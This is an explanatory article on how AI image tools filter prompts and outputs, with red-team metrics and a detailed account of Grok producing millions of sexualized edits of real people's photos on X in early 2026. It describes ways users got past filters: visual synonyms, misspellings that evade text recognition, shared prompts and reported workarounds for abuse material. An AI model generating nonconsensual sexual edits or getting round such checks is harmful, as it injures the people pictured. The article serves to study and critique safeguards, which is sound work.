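# Bypassing the safety filters of public AI image tools with prompts: sexual edits, racial slurs and red-team findings

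## How a public image tool handles a request

A public AI image tool makes or edits pictures from written instructions. Anyone with an account can use one through a chat app, a website or an API (an interface that lets other software send requests). The companies that run these tools forbid some pictures, including sexual images of real people, hate speech and content that exploits children, and build filters to block them. Some users get past the filters by wording their requests carefully. The results repeatedly include sexual edits of real people's photos and pictures that contain racial slurs or racist scenes.

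OpenAI's users create 4 billion images a week across ChatGPT, the coding tool Codex and the API, according to a company figure reported in Mediasat's *OpenAI’s new Images 2.6 model can create animated GIFs* (2026). If one in every million of those were a prohibited image that the filters missed, that would be 4,000 a week.

### One edit, from upload to delivery

Suppose a café owner uploads a photo of a barista outside the shop and types "Make it a snowy evening, and hang a sign in the window that reads 'Soup today'." The typed text is the prompt, and the uploaded picture is the reference photo. Many current tools accept several reference photos at once. *Seeing Is No Longer Believing* (2026) lists Google's Nano Banana Pro as accepting up to 14.

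A prompt filter checks the request's text before the tool generates an image. The filter is usually a machine-learning classifier that scores how likely the text is to break a rule. The café prompt scores near zero and passes. Some tools also examine the photo at this stage. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* (2026), the safety report on its September model, describes a check that analyzes the prompt and reference photo together and is meant to catch malicious edits.

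A language model may then rewrite the request, so the generator may never receive the user's original wording. When a developer calls OpenAI's image tool through a chat model, the chat model automatically revises the prompt and returns the new wording with the picture, according to OpenAI's developer guide *Image generation*. Microsoft offered the same step with DALL-E 3, an OpenAI model that it retired in March 2026. Microsoft's *Prompt transformation* shows a six-word request for a watercolor of the Seattle skyline expanded into a paragraph with a sunset, the Space Needle and Mount Rainier. Microsoft's rewriting instructions also steered requests away from public figures and from sexual or hateful content. Microsoft filtered requests after rewriting them, so the order of these two steps varies from tool to tool.

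The generator, the model that draws, now produces the edited picture with the snow, dusk, barista and sign. An output check scores the image before the user sees it, and the tool delivers it if the score is low enough.

When a tool withholds an image, the form of the refusal often shows which part of the system was responsible. Google Cloud's documentation for Gemini image generation distinguishes a model refusal, in which the model replies in text that it can't make the image, from a filter block, in which the software returns a reason code. OpenAI's API shows whether a block came from the input or the output and gives a broad category, such as "sexual" or "harassment".

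In a chat app, the picture goes only to the person who asked. Some chatbots also work inside social networks and post the picture as a public reply to the post that called them.

### How words become a picture

A separate program, the text encoder, splits the prompt into pieces called tokens and converts them into long lists of numbers called embeddings. Phrases with related meanings get similar embeddings. The image generator receives the embeddings instead of the text and uses them to guide the image it produces.

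Most generators with published designs are diffusion models or close relatives. A diffusion model starts from random noise and removes a little of it at each step until a picture remains. *Beautiful Images, Toxic Words* (Kumar, Dziedzic and colleagues, 2025) writes the network that does this as ε_θ(x_t, t, y). The network takes the noisy picture x_t, the step number t and the numbers y that represent the text, and estimates the noise. The program subtracts the estimate and repeats. With a different y, the same starting noise turns into a different picture, which is what "steering" means here. Instead of working this way, OpenAI's GPT Image models before GPT Image 2 first produced special image tokens, much as a chatbot produces text.

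How well an image generator follows a prompt depends a good deal on its text encoder. Stable Diffusion 1.5, an early open model, used CLIP, which OpenAI trained on 400 million pairs of images and texts to give a picture and its caption similar numerical representations. CLIP captures the subject of a sentence well but its grammar badly. *oboro* (2025) gives "a red cube on top of a blue sphere" as the kind of phrase that T5, a language model from Google, interprets more accurately. Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX.1 use both CLIP and T5. The newest designs often use general language models as encoders. In the comparison in *i1* (2026), both older T5-family encoders and ordinary chat-style language models proved competitive.

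The encoder does only part of the interpretation. Developers usually train it separately and then freeze it, and *Text-to-Image Models Need Less from Text Encoders Than You Think* (2026) reports evidence that the image model does much of the work of combining words into a scene. A prompt filter can run on the encoder's numerical output. In *SafeGuider* (2025), a small classifier converts the embedding of the marker that closes the prompt into a safety score. If the image model settles part of the meaning later, a score computed from the encoder's output can't fully predict the picture.

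Early diffusion models could not draw legible words, such as those on the sign in the café window, and produced letter-like scribbles instead. *TextPecker* (2026) gives the prevailing explanation that the exact spelling degrades as it passes through the encoder. This is plausible, since an encoder built to capture meaning may not preserve the order of the letters in "soup". To fix this, some developers added special tokens for the words to be drawn or switched to encoders that read character by character. Others changed the training data. The Chinese company Alibaba, for example, trained its Qwen-Image model in stages on a text-focused collection, building up to whole paragraphs (*VTR-Bench*, 2026).

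Image models still draw lettering less well than the rest of a picture. *Visual Generation in the New Era*, a survey from April 2026, called lettering the weakest dimension for nearly all the models it covered, partly because one wrong letter spoils a word, while one misshapen snowflake doesn't spoil a picture. But the better models now draw signs, posters and document pages that are easy to read, so people can use them to make a café poster, fake a receipt or put a slur on a shirt.

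### Three barriers

Production systems, meaning tools as the public uses them with all filters on, generally combine three defenses. *RISE* (Kharlapenko, Bratchikov and colleagues, 2026) lists them for the main commercial models: classifiers that reject prompts, moderation of finished images, and generators trained to avoid prohibited content.

The prompt filter takes little computing power and can stop a request before the tool starts generating an image. It checks the user's written request, but it can't check the generated image, which doesn't exist yet. Kumar and colleagues point out that the name of a disease is neutral on a hospital sign but can read as a sexual insult next to people of one ethnic group. If the filter reads only text, it also treats "make it a snowy evening" the same whether the reference photo shows a barista or a child, and this gap is much more serious when the request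 is to change someone's clothes.

An output check examines the generated image, so it can catch a prohibited picture however innocent the prompt was, including one generated by accident. But it cannot tell from the image whether the barista agreed to appear in it, and a check that receives only the result cannot compare it with the original photo to find what the edit changed. Some designs therefore supply the prompt as well. The classifier in *SPOT* (2026) is instructed to treat the image as the primary evidence and the prompt as secondary evidence, for use when the image is ambiguous.

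Words inside a picture need a separate check, because a model trained to detect nudity or blood may not be able to read. One method is optical character recognition (OCR), which extracts the words so that a text classifier can score them. Kumar and colleagues found that small misspellings often hide a word from this check while a person still recognizes it at once. Google's published table of filter codes, for example, lists "toxic" and "vulgar" as checks on the prompt only, "people/face" as a check on the image only, and hate, sexual content and violence as checks on both. A crude word that appears in the image but not in the prompt would therefore be blocked only if it fell under one of the image categories.

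The third barrier is inside the generator. Developers can keep prohibited material out of the training data, and OpenAI says that it filters out explicit images. They can also train the model to respond to a bad request with a harmless picture. OpenAI tested ChatGPT Images 2.0 on prompts written to provoke violations. According to its *System Card* (2026), 22.0% of the images from the ordinary mode broke the rules before any filter acted, compared with 6.7% from the "thinking" mode, which OpenAI trained to turn such requests into safe ones. Kumar and colleagues changed an earlier step, the text encoder. They retrained it to give offensive words the same numbers as harmless words of similar form, so the generator draws the harmless word.

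This barrier comes with the model, even when people download an open model and run it at home, where they can simply switch off an external filter. It is also the hardest barrier to inspect. The generator returns a picture without a score, so an operator can't turn the barrier up or down like a filter. Removing explicit pictures from the training data doesn't remove the general skill of redrawing a person, because a generator that can put a winter coat on the barista must have learned something about bodies and clothes.

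### What a threshold does

A filter gives content a score, commonly between 0 and 1, and blocks it if the score is above a threshold. Google Cloud's *Safety and content filters* describes how this works for the company's text models. Each answer gets one score for the probability that it is harmful and another for how severe the harm would be. Google sorts both scores into four levels, from negligible to high, and the customer chooses the level at which blocking starts.

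One of Google's examples shows the effect of the filter threshold. The prompt asks for rude things to say to the universe after stubbing a toe. The model's answer gets a harassment probability of 0.72 and a severity of 0.31, both of which Google labels "medium". The filter blocks the answer when the threshold is "low and above" but allows it when the threshold is "only high". The answer harasses no one, so the strict setting is over-blocking, which means refusing requests that the rules allow.

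A stricter filter can block more attacks, however. Kharlapenko and colleagues ran one open generator behind OpenAI's moderation software and changed only the threshold on the software's output. At a threshold of 0.85, two automated attack programs got 8.3% and 13.0% of their images through, but at 0.05 they got none through. A threshold of 0.05 blocks anything the filter rates as even slightly likely to break the rules, so ordinary users also have more requests refused.

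### Counting the failures

Red-teaming means testing a system by trying to make it break its own rules. The main result is usually the attack success rate, the share of attempts that produce a prohibited image. This rate depends heavily on what counts as an attempt and who judges the result.

Kharlapenko and colleagues send each prompt to the tool three times, because generators produce a different image on each run. A prompt counts as a success if at least one of the three images scores at or above the judge's threshold, and the attack success rate is the share of tested prompts that succeed. Counting by image instead would give a different rate for the same, equally safe tool. For example, if every test prompt has an independent 5% chance of producing a prohibited picture on each run, the rate is 5% counted by image and 1 − 0.95³, or about 14%, counted by prompt.

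The judge is the person or model that decides whether a test image breaks the rules. Precision and recall measure how good a judge or filter is. Precision is the share of flagged images that are violations, and recall is the share of violations that are flagged.

In an invented test of 100 images, 10 break the rules. A judge with a high threshold flags 8 images, and 6 of those are real violations. Its precision is 6 out of 8, or 75%, and its recall is 6 out of 10, or 60%. With a lower threshold, the judge flags 20 images and finds 9 of the 10 violations, so recall rises to 90% and precision falls to 45%. A tester who reports the share of images flagged would give an attack success rate of 8% in the first case and 20% in the second, although the true rate is 10% in both.

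Real judges can be much worse than either of these. On nudity tests of DALL-E 3, Kharlapenko and colleagues compared several judges from earlier research with human labels. NudeNet, a nudity detector, had a precision of 0.67 and a recall of 0.08, so it missed more than nine in ten violations. InternVL2, a model that reads images and text, had a recall of 0.79 and a precision of 0.35, so about two in three of the images it flagged were flagged wrongly. Human labels are imperfect too. The annotators, who were members of the research team, agreed only moderately about nudity and poorly about hateful images, where their agreement score was 0.24 (0 is chance and 1 is complete agreement). Success rates for racist content are therefore more uncertain than the published percentages suggest.

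### Written rules and enforced rules

A tool's policy states what users may not make. Its filters are software that approximates the policy, so they block some permitted requests and allow some prohibited ones.

Google's policy for image generation forbids sexually explicit content and hate speech, but customers can adjust how strictly the software filters some of it. Google Cloud's *Responsible AI and usage guidelines for Imagen*, which covers another of the company's image models, documents one setting for the strictness of output filtering and another for whether the model may draw people, faces and children. OpenAI's API also offers a standard filter and a less restrictive one. Changing these settings affects what gets through but does not change the policy.

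Filters also block requests that the policy permits. In *Imagen 3 filter sensitivity*, the developer mkcoder describes asking for a close-up of a determined man called John Smith with short brown hair and a sharp suit, using a permissive setting that allowed images of adults. Google's service blocked the request with a code that the company's table assigns to celebrities detected in the prompt. The made-up name may have triggered the block, but one forum post isn't enough to confirm that. Enforcement can also differ between one company's products. In *API Issue*, a post on OpenAI's forum, another developer complained that the API at its less restrictive setting rejected image requests that ChatGPT always fulfilled. A refusal is therefore only weak evidence that a picture breaks the rules, and users can't infer from a delivered picture that the rules allow it.

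## Photos altered through public replies on X

The best-documented sexual edits of real people's photos come from Grok, a chatbot on X (formerly Twitter) built by Elon Musk's company xAI, which owned X at the time. Users could tag Grok's account under someone's post, and it could reply in the same thread with an altered copy of the photo in that post. Because these replies were public, reporters and researchers could collect and count the pictures. They have much less to collect from tools that deliver pictures only to the person who asked.

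### From tagged questions to undressing edits

In early March 2025, Grok began answering X posts that tagged it. Users could ask it questions in their own posts with few restrictions, according to heise online's *Grok can now also be marked in posts on X*. In *Grok in the Wild*, Mei, Wolfe and colleagues sampled 41,735 exchanges from mid-August to mid-November 2025 and classed about half as requests for information and a fifth as fact-checking. Only 0.1% of Grok's posts in that sample included an image or other media.

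Grok could already undress people in photos, however. In May 2025 Kolina Koltai, a researcher at the investigative group Bellingcat, alerted the technology news site 404 Media to a pattern in the replies under women's photos, which Maiberg (2025) described in *Elon Musk's Grok AI Will 'Remove Her Clothes' In Public, On X*. A user replied to a photo with a few plain words, and Grok posted a version in the same thread that showed the woman in a bikini or lingerie. Sometimes it instead posted a link to a separate chat that would generate the picture. Grok rejected requests for complete nudity.

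Newcombe reports in *Elon Musk's Grok AI Is as Gross as You Might Expect* that the practice seems to have caught on first in Kenya and that dozens of users were making such requests. When the South African activist Phumzile Van Damme asked Grok to explain the edits, it generated a reply attributing them to "a gap in our safeguards". Many articles about Grok quote such replies as if they were company statements, but a chatbot can generate a convincing account of its own filters without any information about them.

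The photography site Digital Camera World reported that Grok was refusing similar requests on images posted after May 7, so xAI was able to block at least the most obvious wording within days of a news story. In August, civil society organizations wrote to warn that xAI's image tool was close to setting off a flood of nonconsensual deepfakes, one signatory later told Reuters. By December the same kind of edit was working again, and Digital Camera World's *The internet is calling out Grok for "nudifying" photos* treated the new wave as a repeat of the old one. It is unclear why the May refusals no longer applied.

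### The edit button and the New Year surge

On December 25, 2025, Musk promoted a new way to edit pictures on X. A user hovered over any image on the site, clicked "Edit Image" and typed a change, and Grok returned the altered version in seconds. PetaPixel's *X Users Have the Power to Edit Any Image Without Permission* (2025) reported that X had turned the button on by default, didn't notify people when a stranger edited their image, and gave them no way to opt out. Some users suggested posting pictures as GIFs, which didn't show the button but had lower quality. Others asked people in their profiles to leave their photos alone, which Roboin's *X (Twitter) adds a button to edit other people's images with Grok* (2025) called the only thing they could do.

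Roboin also pointed out that the phone app had already offered the function since at least April, behind a long press on the image. The button mainly made it easier to find.

The surge followed Elon Musk's posts of December 31 more closely than the launch of this button, though news reports often tie it to the button. Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026), in the New York Times article *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, date the surge in interest to that day, when Musk shared a Grok picture of himself in a bikini and another that put a woman's undressed body on a SpaceX rocket. In the nine days before those posts, which include the button's launch, Grok's account published 311,762 images, or about 35,000 a day. In the nine days from December 31 to January 8, it published more than 4.4 million, or about 490,000 a day. Requests to undress people had already been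 increasing through December, so Musk's posts didn't start the practice.

Reuters' *Elon Musk's Grok AI floods X with sexualized photos of women* (2026) describes what happened to Julie Yukari, a musician in Rio de Janeiro. She posted a photo of herself with her cat just before midnight on New Year's Eve. The next day she saw notifications that users were asking Grok to put her in a bikini. She assumed the tool would refuse, but nearly naked pictures of her were soon circulating on X.

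The company's first reaction was to dismiss the story. xAI had answered an earlier question from Reuters about sexualized images of children with the words "Legacy Media Lies". On January 3 X's safety account posted its first official response, which threatened users who prompted Grok for illegal content with suspension and legal consequences. Ars Technica's *X blames users for Grok-generated CSAM; no fixes announced* (2026) noted that the response announced no change to the tool itself. (CSAM stands for child sexual abuse material.)

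### What the January limits covered

X announced two restrictions in the following days. On January 9, Grok began telling users on X that they needed a paid subscription to generate and edit images, according to Bloomberg's *XAI Limits Grok Images After Uproar Over Sexualized Content* (2026). Conger and colleagues date the subscription requirement to January 8. Until then, the features had been free up to a daily limit.

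Thubron (2026) explains in *X blocks Grok from generating revealing images of real people* that the restriction stopped only free users who asked for a public reply. Those users could still use the edit button on the website or a long press in the phone app, and the separate Grok app had not changed. Grok's own website required no login, according to *Grok'd*, an analysis by the Centre for Information Resilience (CIR), a research group.

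Subscribers could still ask for the same edits after the change. *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026), a policy brief from AI Forensics, a European nonprofit that investigates online platforms, reports that accounts with X's paid verification mark made 22% of the images before the change and virtually all of them afterwards. The limit therefore shut out the people behind nearly four in five of the earlier images.

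One good argument for charging, made by CIR, is that subscribers leave billing details, which makes them easier to identify and makes it harder for them to return under a new name after a ban. Even paying in cryptocurrency, which X accepts, adds effort for a casual user. But this helps only if X acts on what it knows about abusers, and its early record was poor. A 23-year-old student told Bloomberg that she and her friends had reported sexual edits of her photo and received no answer. When she reported another post by one of the users responsible, X replied that it had found no violation of its rules.

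On January 14, X announced a second limit, on the content of edits. It said it had taken technical steps to stop its Grok account from editing photos of real people to show them in bikinis or other revealing clothes, for all users, including paying subscribers. X also promised to block users from generating such images of real people through the Grok account and through Grok inside X "in those jurisdictions where it's illegal" (Kapoor, 2026, *Musk's xAI curbs sexually explicit image generation in Grok*).

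The first promise covers the account that posts public replies. The second also covers the Grok features built into X, but only in some countries. Neither covers Grok's separate app and website, which still let users make sexual content in private, according to Conger and colleagues. On X, the Grok account was largely ignoring requests for bikinis but still produced pictures of women in leotards and one-piece swimsuits.

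AI Forensics found that people in underwear, swimwear or similar made up about half of the images in its sample from the end of December and less than 10% by January 13 and 14. Most of the fall came before X's announcement or on the same day. X may have tightened its filters without saying so, and the paywall may have changed who was asking, but the sample can't separate the two effects. Reuters reporters who tested Grok afterwards still obtained sexualized images, according to Irish Examiner's *Grok still produces sexualized images*.

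In March 2026 X further restricted Grok by allowing only subscribers, who paid $8 or $40 a month, to tag it under posts (Hüseynzadə, 2026, *The function to ask questions to the aGrok chatbot in X*). Free users could still reach the chatbot through its own tab, according to GameRevolution's *X Restricts Access To 'Ask Grok' to Premium Users*.

### What a public reply changes

If the barista from the café photo posts that picture on her X account, a stranger can alter it by typing one line under her post to an image tool that replies in public. The tool uses the photo already in the post, and the altered version appears beneath the original. In an ordinary chat app, the stranger would have to save the photo, upload it, and then decide whether to show anyone the result.

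In *Grok Unleashed*, written for AI Forensics, Bouchaud (2026) collected 50,000 posts that mentioned Grok between December 25 and January 1. Of these, 95.3% were replies, and in 97.5% of the replies, the person tagging Grok had not written the original post. About 93% of all the mentions therefore came from someone writing under another person's post. Bouchaud estimated that at least a quarter of the mentions asked for an image, and many others were ordinary questions. The later AI Forensics brief mistakenly describes all 50,000 as image requests.

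Most of the targets were not famous. In Bouchaud's separate sample of Grok's images, the labeling software identified a public figure in only 6%. The Brazilian lawmaker Erika Hilton, who reported X and Grok to federal prosecutors, complained that users could get Grok to alter any published photo, according to Fortune (2026).

The second difference is that the tool publishes the picture itself. On a website that hosts fake images, somebody has to make a picture and then choose to post it. X's system combined these steps, so nobody looked at the image before it was public. Moderators normally deal with posts that already exist, so only a filter on the request or a check on the output could stop a picture before other people saw it.

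A public reply on X may be seen by few people. Mei and colleagues found in the autumn of 2025 that half of Grok's replies had 20 views or fewer after 48 hours, while the posts that started those conversations had a median of 39,304. Those replies were nearly all text, and sexual pictures may well have attracted more attention. But a reply with few views can still do a lot of damage when the people who see it are the woman in the photo, her friends and others who read the replies to her post. In The Star's *Musk's Grok AI generated thousands of undressed images per hour on X* (2026), a reprint of a Bloomberg report, Carrie Goldberg, a lawyer who specializes in online sex crimes, pointed to the combination of a free tool and a built-in distribution system.

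Public replies also show the wording of each request next to its result, so anyone reading the thread can copy what worked. CIR found dozens of near-identical requests in one hour on January 7, and more than half of the requests it collected used similar or repeated language. According to The Guardian, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin found users coaching one another on prompts. Protesting could make the abuse worse, as when Yukari complained on X about what had happened to her and other users began asking Grok for still more explicit pictures of her.

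X users altered people's photos without asking them, and X gave the people pictured little recourse. Someone whose photo was altered by a stranger in a reply could find out from a notification, as Yukari did, but the edit button gave no notice. Mikomi, a costume performer, told Bloomberg that she had posted a message telling Grok she did not consent to edits of her photos and had blocked its account, but that neither worked. When other victims argued with Grok in the replies, it often generated an apology and a promise to delete the images, but many stayed online.

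### Counting the images

Some published counts of sexualized Grok images are several times higher than others, and articles often quote them together as if they measured the same thing.

Bouchaud produced the first large analysis. On January 2 he collected 20,000 images that the Grok account had posted between December 25 and January 1, without filtering by content. About 8,500 users had requested them. He then used a Google model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, to label whether each image showed a person, the person's apparent sex and age, and whether the person wore "minimal attire" such as underwear or a bikini. The model labeled 53% of the images as showing people in minimal attire, and 81% of the people in those images appeared to be women. A manual check of 100 images gave the same proportions.

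The model also classified 2% of the images, about 400, as showing someone who appeared to be 18 or younger. This group includes ordinary pictures of clothed children and teenagers, and some 18-year-olds, so the 2% is not the share of sexualized images of children, as many readers assumed. Bouchaud checked the group by hand and identified 30 images of girls or young women in minimal attire, or 0.15% of the whole sample. Kapoor's article wrongly gives the 2% as a share of the people in minimal attire. All these figures also depend on guessing ages from faces that software has redrawn.

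For ten minutes around midday Eastern Time on January 2, Reuters reporters counted 102 public attempts to have Grok put people in bikinis. Grok complied fully in at least 21 cases and partly in seven more. Most of the people targeted were young women. The count is small, but it is one of the few that recorded the results of the requests.

Genevieve Oh, an independent researcher who studies deepfakes, watched the Grok account for 24 hours on January 5 and 6. She counted about 6,700 images an hour that were sexually suggestive or undressed someone, and calculated that 85% of Grok's images were sexualized. Bloomberg's report on her work does not explain how she classified them. It compares her figure with an average of 79 new undressing images an hour on the five other leading websites for such material. That average covers only images people chose to upload, so it misses any that were made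 in private undressing apps and never posted, while her figure counts what one tool generated.

Conger and colleagues at The New York Times used data from Tweet Binder, a company that collects posts from X, to establish that Grok published more than 4.4 million images between December 31 and January 8. They ran 525,000 images from January 1 to 7 through two AI models, one to find pictures with women in them and one to decide whether the pictures were sexual, and checked a selection by hand. They conservatively estimated that at least 41% of the 4.4 million images, or 1.8 million, were sexualized images of women. The US House of Representatives has a copy of the article in its document record, but this doesn't mean that Congress checked the numbers.

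The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a nonprofit that campaigns against online abuse, published a larger estimate on the same day, January 22. It used AI to help classify a random sample of 20,000 of the 4.6 million images that Grok had posted over 11 days from December 29. An image counted as sexualized if, for example, it showed a person in a sexual position or in revealing clothing such as underwear or swimwear. The sample contained 12,995 such images, or 65%, which scales up to about 3 million, according to a table in The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*. That is 190 a minute, according to Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*. Musk had sued CCDH in 2023 over an earlier study. A court dismissed that suit, and an appeal was pending when the estimate came out.

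CCDH also found 101 sexualized images of children in its sample, from which it estimated a total of more than 23,000. With so few cases, another random sample of the same size could easily have contained 80 or 120, so sampling error alone gives a range of roughly 19,000 to 28,000. That range doesn't account for mistakes about age. The same calculation for the 3 million figure gives a margin of only about 30,000 either way, but a different definition of "sexualized" could change that figure much more.

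| Count | Period | What it counted | Sexualized share | Rate per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bouchaud | Dec 25 to Jan 1 | Images with a person in minimal attire | 53% | No total |
| Reuters | Ten minutes on Jan 2 | Requests for bikini edits | Not measured | About 610 requests |
| Oh, in The Star | 24 hours, Jan 5 to 6 | Sexually suggestive or undressing images | 85% | 6,700 images |
| Conger and colleagues | Dec 31 to Jan 8 | Sexualized images of women | At least 41% | About 8,300 images |
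| CCDH, in The Decoder | 11 days from Dec 29 | Sexualized images of men, women or children | 65% | About 11,400 images |

The hourly rates for Reuters, the Times and CCDH are averages calculated from their totals, so they don't show how much the traffic varied from day to day.

### Why the figures differ

Much of the gap between the Times and CCDH figures exists because the Times left out men. Applying the same restriction to Bouchaud's sample gives about 43% for women in minimal attire (81% of 53%), close to the Times's 41%. The two teams used different software and definitions and mostly studied different days, so their agreement is better evidence than either figure alone. It suggests that roughly two in five of Grok's public images in this period showed women in little clothing or in a sexual way.

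Oh's rate of 6,700 images an hour and the Times's rate of 8,300 don't really confirm each other. They are close only because Oh found a much higher share of such images in a much smaller total. If 6,700 images were 85% of the total, Grok was posting about 7,900 images an hour on January 5 and 6. The Times's total works out at about 20,400 an hour across its nine days, which include those two. Either Grok posted fewer images than usual while Oh was watching, or her collection missed many.

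Reuters' rate is lower because it covers one kind of request at one time of day, early in the surge, and includes only what reporters could find by looking. CIR's count from five days later is also limited. It collected 1,641 requests in an hour, and 98% of those aimed at women were sexualized. But CIR searched by keyword, because X limits how much data outsiders can download, and a search for abusive wording will return mostly abusive requests. The Trinity College sample of about 500 posts, nearly three-quarters of them requests for nonconsensual images, is also too small to show much about the total. CIR's data is more useful for showing what the requests were like. Those aimed at men were less often sexual and more often meant to humiliate, including through racial caricature.

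Deletion affects all of these counts. Most of the requests that Reuters tallied had disappeared from X within 90 minutes. In the autumn, Mei and colleagues could no longer retrieve 15% of Grok's replies after 48 hours, and spot checks showed that a reply usually vanished when the user deleted the request. Samples collected days later therefore miss some images, and they understate the sexual share if people who ask for sexual edits delete their requests more often than other users do.

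None of the large counts measured consent. CCDH's definition covers clothing and poses, so an image can meet it whether or not the person agreed. Yet OECD's *Grok AI Generated Millions of Non-Consensual Sexualized Images, Including Minors* (2026), an entry labeled "AI generated" in a database of AI incidents, describes the estimate as 3 million "non-consensual" images. MLex's *X's Grok chatbot generated 3 million sexualized deepfakes in 11 days* (2026) makes a similar leap by using "deepfakes" in its title, a word that usually means fake pictures of real people. Some adult performers joined the trend. According to Esports.gg's *How "Hey Grok" turned X's AI into a sexualized free-for-all*, the OnlyFans creator Sophie Rain's posts of this kind drew 30 million impressions on January 2 alone.

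Most of the sexual edits were probably nonconsensual, since people nearly always tagged Grok under someone else's post and complaints came from many countries. But nobody has established what share was consensual, and the CCDH figure of "3 million sexualized images" doesn't separate edits by consent.

### Refusals and evasion

These records count the images Grok produced, but a safety test would also need to count the requests it refused. Every published count is compatible with both a low and a high refusal rate. The 1.8 million images in the Times's estimate, for example, could have come from 2 million requests, of which Grok refused about one in ten, or from 10 million, of which it refused more than four in five.

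Of the 102 attempts Reuters counted, 28 succeeded at least in part, but Reuters didn't report the other 74 as refusals. Its count of successes is a minimum, and many posts vanished before anyone could follow them up. A missing reply from Grok isn't a refusal either. Mei and colleagues found that Grok answered only about 62% of the posts that tagged it in the autumn, most of which asked for nothing forbidden, and free users had daily limits on images.

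X could settle this from its own logs, which would show each request with its result. Outsiders have struggled to get even the public part of this data. Marsh writes in *Sexualized images on X* that X blocked a research project on such images by AlgorithmWatch, a nonprofit that studies automated systems.

It is also hard to tell how many users got past a filter and how many never encountered one. AI Forensics wrote that users in its sample "did not need to circumvent the system", because simple requests were enough. Bouchaud had already reached a similar conclusion about Grok images of Nazi and Islamic State symbols, which users had asked for outright. The repeated wording in CIR's data fits this too. A prompt filter that looked for a few dozen stock phrases would have caught a large part of those requests, and CIR recommended one.

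But some filter existed. Grok rejected requests for full nudity in May 2025, and in January Reuters found cases where it only partly complied. On January 9, CIR's analysts took 15 minutes to find two workarounds that people were using to make child sexual abuse material with Grok, which implies that it blocked some requests. The coaching that the Trinity College researcher saw could have been about evading refusals, or just about getting more revealing pictures from a tool that already complied. Grok seems to have allowed bikini and underwear edits freely and blocked the worst material only weakly, but there is no way to count how many people tried to get around its filter.

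Outsiders also cannot tell whether xAI ran an output check on these pictures. The public record would look the same if xAI had no check or if its threshold was so high that swimwear and underwear passed. The Times found its 1.8 million images with ready-made software, and its article links to OpenAI's moderation service, the same product line that Kharlapenko and colleagues used as a filter in their threshold tests. A similar classifier could have scored each picture before Grok's account posted it.

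CIR argues that basic safeguards work, because people have abused ChatGPT and Google's Nano Banana "far less visibly" than Grok. This is probably at least partly right, since ChatGPT refused when Bloomberg asked it to put real people in sexualized clothing. But those tools deliver their pictures privately, so any sexual edits their users do get through won't appear under the victim's post, and researchers who collect public posts won't find them.

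## Why a filter that reads only the prompt fails

Prompt filters are inexpensive to run, and they work well against people who ask for a prohibited picture in plain words, as many users did on X. But a prompt leaves out most of what makes a picture harmful, so a better classifier that reads only the prompt would still miss it.

### The argument

The case against relying on the prompt alone has four steps:

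1. Whether a request breaks the rules depends on the finished image, the reference photo and whether the person in the photo agreed.
2. A prompt filter receives only the words.
3. Some wordings lead to a prohibited image in one case and an allowed image in another.
4. The filter gives the same words the same answer, so it must get one of those cases wrong.

Suppose the barista uploads a photo of herself and asks the tool to swap her coat for swimwear, for a poster advertising the café's beach party. A stranger copies the same photo from her X account and types the same request. A filter that reads only the prompt can't tell the two requests apart, so it either stops the barista from editing her own photo or lets the stranger edit it too.

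A company could avoid the dilemma by changing the rule instead of the filter, roughly as X did in January when it banned bikini edits of real people. Such a rule applies even when the person consents, so the barista couldn't make her poster. But the filter would still have to check the uploaded picture, because the same request is allowed if the picture shows a cartoon character or a shop mannequin.

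A filter that reads only the prompt has an unavoidable error rate for each wording. Let p be the share of requests with that wording that break the rules. The filter is wrong in a share p of cases if it allows the wording and 1 − p if it blocks it, so its lowest possible error rate is the smaller of the two. For "make it a snowy evening", p is close to 0, and for an explicit request for a sexual picture of a named celebrity it is close to 1, so the filter can handle both with few errors. If p is 0.3 for the swimwear request, at least 30 of every 100 answers will be wrong, however large the filter's model is.

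Operators don't usually treat letting a prohibited image through and refusing a legitimate request as equally bad. If the first is k times as bad as the second, the filter should block a wording whenever the share of people using it to get a prohibited image is greater than 1/(k + 1). With k = 19, the cutoff is 5%, so the filter may refuse a wording that nearly 95 of every 100 people use innocently.

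This shows that errors must exist, but not how common they are. That depends on how often people use ambiguous wordings, which only tests and real traffic can show.

### How the words mislead

The simplest prompt filter is a list of forbidden words. OpenAI used such lists for DALL-E 3, together with classifiers and several other checks. The *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023) describes "visual synonyms", harmless words that lead the generator to draw something OpenAI wanted to block. Blocking every harmless word that could be used this way would make the tool useless. The card presents this as a weakness of input classifiers in general and a reason to add further layers.

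Lists also block harmless prompts. In *OVERT*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2025) collected 4,600 harmless image prompts that sound dangerous. One asks for a tutorial on using fireworks to destroy buildings in the video game Minecraft. DALL-E 3 and the commercial model FLUX1.1-Pro refused it, while Google's Imagen 3 and the open model Stable Diffusion 3.5 drew it. Cheng and colleagues attribute such refusals partly to models reacting to sensitive keywords regardless of context.

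Some phrases change meaning depending on the picture they appear in. Kumar and colleagues found that "yellow fever", the name of a disease, could become a sexual insult beside people of one ethnic group. None of the ready-made toxic-text detectors they tried flagged it. A detector that did would also block a request for a vaccination poster, so tuning it only trades missed insults for blocked legitimate requests. Kumar and colleagues cite earlier work arguing that a filter needs to check both the prompt and the generated image.

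*When the Prompt Becomes Visual* (Hou, Sun et al., 2026) showed that a photo can also carry the instruction while the text field stays empty.

Finally, the same prompt gives a different picture on each run. In *When Understanding Becomes a Risk*, Leng, Chu and colleagues (2026) used seven open models to generate ten images for each of 1,184 prompts meant to provoke violations, and judged the images with OpenAI's moderation software. In one test of 30 such prompts in Chinese on Janus, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, the median prompt produced violations in about 15% of its images, and no prompt produced them in more than six of its ten. A prompt filter must allow or block all ten images together. If it allows a prompt with a 15% chance of a violation, a user who runs it ten times has about an 80% chance of getting at least one prohibited picture.

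Whether a risky prompt produces a risky image also depends on the generator behind the filter. For *InGuard* (2026), researchers at Alibaba wrote prompts from real photos and ran them through five open models. The risky prompts produced risky images between 21.6% and 94% of the time, depending on the category and the model, while the harmless ones did so at most 3.2% of the time. For sexual prompts alone, the share ranged from 30.5% to 76.9%, depending on the model. A company that tunes its prompt filter for one generator may have to tune it again when it releases a new one.

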